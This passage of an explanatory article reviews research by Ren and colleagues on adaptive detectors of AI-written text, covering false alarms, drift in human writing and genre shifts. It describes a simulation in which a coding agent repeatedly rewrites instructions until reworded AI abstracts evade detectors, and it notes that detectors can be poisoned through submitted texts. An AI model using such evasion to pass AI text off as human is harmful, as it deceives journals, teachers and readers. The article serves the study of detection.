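Recall is consistently high, which is what an operator wants when a new open model appears. But the detector flags 3% to 13% of human texts, too many for a journal that can tolerate only 1%. The rate is this high partly because Ren and colleagues flagged every text that scored above 0.5 instead of using human texts to set the threshold. The AUC was about 0.99 or higher for all four generators, so a stricter threshold might keep much of the recall, but the tests don't show how much.

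Adaptation also slightly lowers the detection rate when nothing important has changed. RAID includes 11 simple ways to disguise AI text. The supervised detector caught at least 98% of the texts disguised in ten of these ways, and for nine of those ten, the adaptive detector's rate was 1 to 7 percentage points lower. For the eleventh, the supervised detector caught 60% and the adaptive one 100%.

### Three rounds of rewriting and retraining

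Ren and colleagues simulated the contest between developers and evaders by having a coding agent, Claude Code, try to defeat each detector in turn. The agent wrote instructions for a language model to reword AI-written abstracts without changing their content, checked the detector's verdicts, and revised the instructions until most of the reworded abstracts passed as human. The developer's side then updated its detector, and the next round began.

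In each round, the supervised detector had trained on labelled text from every earlier round but not on the new rewrites. The adaptive detector had no labels for the new rewrites either, but its unlabelled batch included some of those rewrites.

| | Rewritten AI text caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, ordinary AI abstracts | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Pangram, rewritten abstracts | 24.1% | 61.8% |
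| Supervised detector, third round | 30.8% | 60.9% |
| Adaptive detector, third round | 99.0% | 95.0% |

(The first row is for comparison, since those abstracts had no rewriting.) The adaptive detector caught 90.5% of the rewrites that got past Pangram.

Retraining on earlier attacks made evasion harder. The agent needed about 10 sets of instructions to defeat Pangram, 15 to defeat the supervised detector in the second round and 35 in the third. But it succeeded every time, and a few dozen attempts take an evader little effort.

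Going by the third-round figures, both detectors wrongly flagged about 9% of human sentences, so the adaptive detector's higher recall did not come from flagging more sentences of every kind. That rate is still high. If 500 of 10,000 sentences were AI-written, the adaptive detector would catch 495 and wrongly flag about 855 human ones, so only 37% of its flags would be right. Judging a whole document by all its sentences should reduce false alarms, but not if the detector repeatedly flags the same human writer's sentences.

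The comparison also favours the adaptive detector because the 99% recall was measured after it had adapted to the agent's rewrites. The agent worked against a version whose batch stayed fixed until the agent had defeated it. Ren and colleagues then gave the detector a new batch that included the successful rewrites and measured its recall. Before receiving such a batch, the adaptive detector was as easy to defeat as a supervised one, so the first rewrites to arrive would get through.

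In another respect, the researchers point out, the simulation was probably harder on the detector than real use would be, because an evader would have no fixed target if the detector kept changing.

They also had GPT-5.5 compare 100 abstracts with their rewrites, since a detector could appear to fail simply because a rewrite had lost most of its content. GPT-5.5 found that most rewrites kept the original information. Changes in content had little to do with whether a rewrite escaped detection.

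Ren and colleagues tested how much unlabelled text a detector needs by adding growing numbers of rewritten AI sentences to a fixed batch of 5,000 human sentences and 15,000 ordinary AI sentences. Recall on the rewrites rose quickly, so only a small number was needed, and recall on ordinary AI text stayed high. This is encouraging for an operator who faces several generators at once, but all the rewrites in a round came from one set of instructions and one language model, so they were probably more alike than the output of many different humanizers.

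### Human writing changes too

A detector can also go out of date because people's writing changes, which causes more false alarms. This is difficult to measure after 2022 because nobody can be sure which recent texts are human. Ren and colleagues therefore pretended that language models had spread after 2010. They trained a supervised detector on abstracts from that year and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on abstracts up to 2020, all of which people wrote without modern AI.

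In this test, the adaptive detector trained on known AI text, which anyone can generate, instead of known human text. It also trained on an unlabelled batch of sentences from the test year, half of them written by humans.

| Detector | Human sentences flagged, 2010 | Human sentences flagged, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| Adaptive | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Hybrid (also has labelled human text from 2010) | 8.9% | 14.1% |

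A typical abstract from 2020 has seven sentences, so the supervised detector would wrongly flag nearly two of them.

The same drift distorts estimates of how common AI writing is. A widely used method by Weixin Liang and colleagues estimates the share of AI-written sentences in a collection from its word frequencies. With 2010 as its reference year, the method put the AI share at 2.3% for abstracts from 2010 and 15.1% for those from 2020, when the true share was about zero. A researcher who compares recent papers with old ones could therefore mistake ordinary changes in word use for AI use.

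The adaptive detector was steadier but caught less AI text than the supervised one. Ren and colleagues suggest that a detector learns more from labelled human writing than from labelled AI writing because human writing is more varied. The hybrid caught almost as much AI text as the supervised detector and raised fewer false alarms. Ren and colleagues expect a well-tuned hybrid to be the best choice in practice.

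Drift since 2022 could be faster, particularly if people pick up habits from the AI text they read. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed 638,937 preprints from before and after ChatGPT's release. They tested whether the trend in each feature of the abstracts changed slope in November 2022. In every field they studied, words became longer and sentence structure flatter than the earlier trend implied. On a standard readability formula, the difficulty of abstracts about AI rose by about half a school grade per year more than the earlier trend implied, and that of medical abstracts by about a sixth of a grade more.

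These figures mix later abstracts written by AI with later abstracts by people whose style has changed, and Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute the change to either. The difference matters to a detector's developer because the detector should catch AI writing but ignore changes in how people write.

Ren and colleagues tried to isolate the second kind. They used adaptive detectors to pick out sentences from 2025 abstracts that were very likely human, then compared them with sentences from 2020. A model could tell the two years apart fairly well by subject matter (AUC 0.752), since newer papers discuss things like chain-of-thought reasoning, but hardly at all by style (AUC 0.549). A detector trained on old text may therefore be treating new subjects as a sign of AI. But the selection left out people who now write like a language model, so the test probably understates the change in style.

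Verified human text from after 2022 would solve much of this problem, but it is scarce. Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a tool that estimates how often people use words in more than 40 languages, because AI text had contaminated its sources. "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans," Speer wrote, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. A developer could pay people to write new texts, but would have to make sure that they didn't use AI.

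The shortage also weakens the usual check on false alarms. Pangram's very low false positive rates come largely from texts written before ChatGPT, so they can't reveal a rise in false positives on writing from 2026.

### Where adaptation could fail

Whether the method uses human or AI text as the known class, texts of that class in the batch have to resemble the known examples. In real use, human and AI text both change at the same time, and Ren and colleagues did not test this.

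Their RAID results show that detectors can wrongly flag many human texts when the genre changes. In five tests, the detectors moved from one genre to another, such as from abstracts to news. The adaptive detector caught at least 99% of the AI texts but wrongly flagged 33% to 87% of the human ones, while the supervised detector wrongly flagged 76% to 90%. The adaptive detector's batch contained AI text from the new genre but human text only from the old one, so it probably learned to treat the new genre as a sign of AI. Including human texts from the new genre in the batch might not help much, because they would still look unlike the known human texts.

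People who write unusually could be at risk for the same reason. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors were not adaptive and are now old. But if a company's known human texts include few such essays and its unlabelled batch includes many, adaptation could push the detector towards flagging them.

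The AI text in the batch must also be plentiful and similar enough to stand out. In the tests on abstracts, half to three-quarters of the AI-and-human batch was AI-written. A platform where 5% of posts are AI-written would give the method a much weaker signal. Garg and colleagues measured an error of 3 points on photographs with a good network. If the method overestimated the platform's human share by that much, it would put the AI share at 2% instead of 5%, and step 3 would set aside most of the AI texts as human. A teacher with 30 essays could not use the method. A large detection company could, though it would have to combine texts from many customers and genres.

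Gathering a batch also takes time. If one submission in 1,000 comes from a new open-weight model, an operator needs about 100,000 submissions to receive 100 examples. Training takes comparatively little computing. Ren and colleagues trained all the models for their rewriting experiments in 53 hours on one graphics card. A company like Pangram would use a much larger detector, and would have to rebuild its systems to train on batches of incoming texts. The detector's verdict on the same essay could also change from week to week, which would complicate a student's appeal.

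Anyone who can submit texts can influence what the detector learns. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that such poisoning is possible but did not test it. Someone might flood the service with misleading texts so that a kind of AI writing passes as human, or so that the detector starts to flag the writing of a particular group of people. An operator could limit how many texts each account contributes to a batch, and could test every adapted version on labelled texts before using it. Those labelled texts would need to be recent, and recent texts known to be written by humans are difficult to collect.

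Finally, adaptation would not help if the gap between human and AI writing closed, which may happen. Text only partly written by AI is a more immediate problem. Ren and colleagues tested only texts written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, when a model was asked only to make abstracts clearer, even a detector trained on that model's text missed about a quarter of them.
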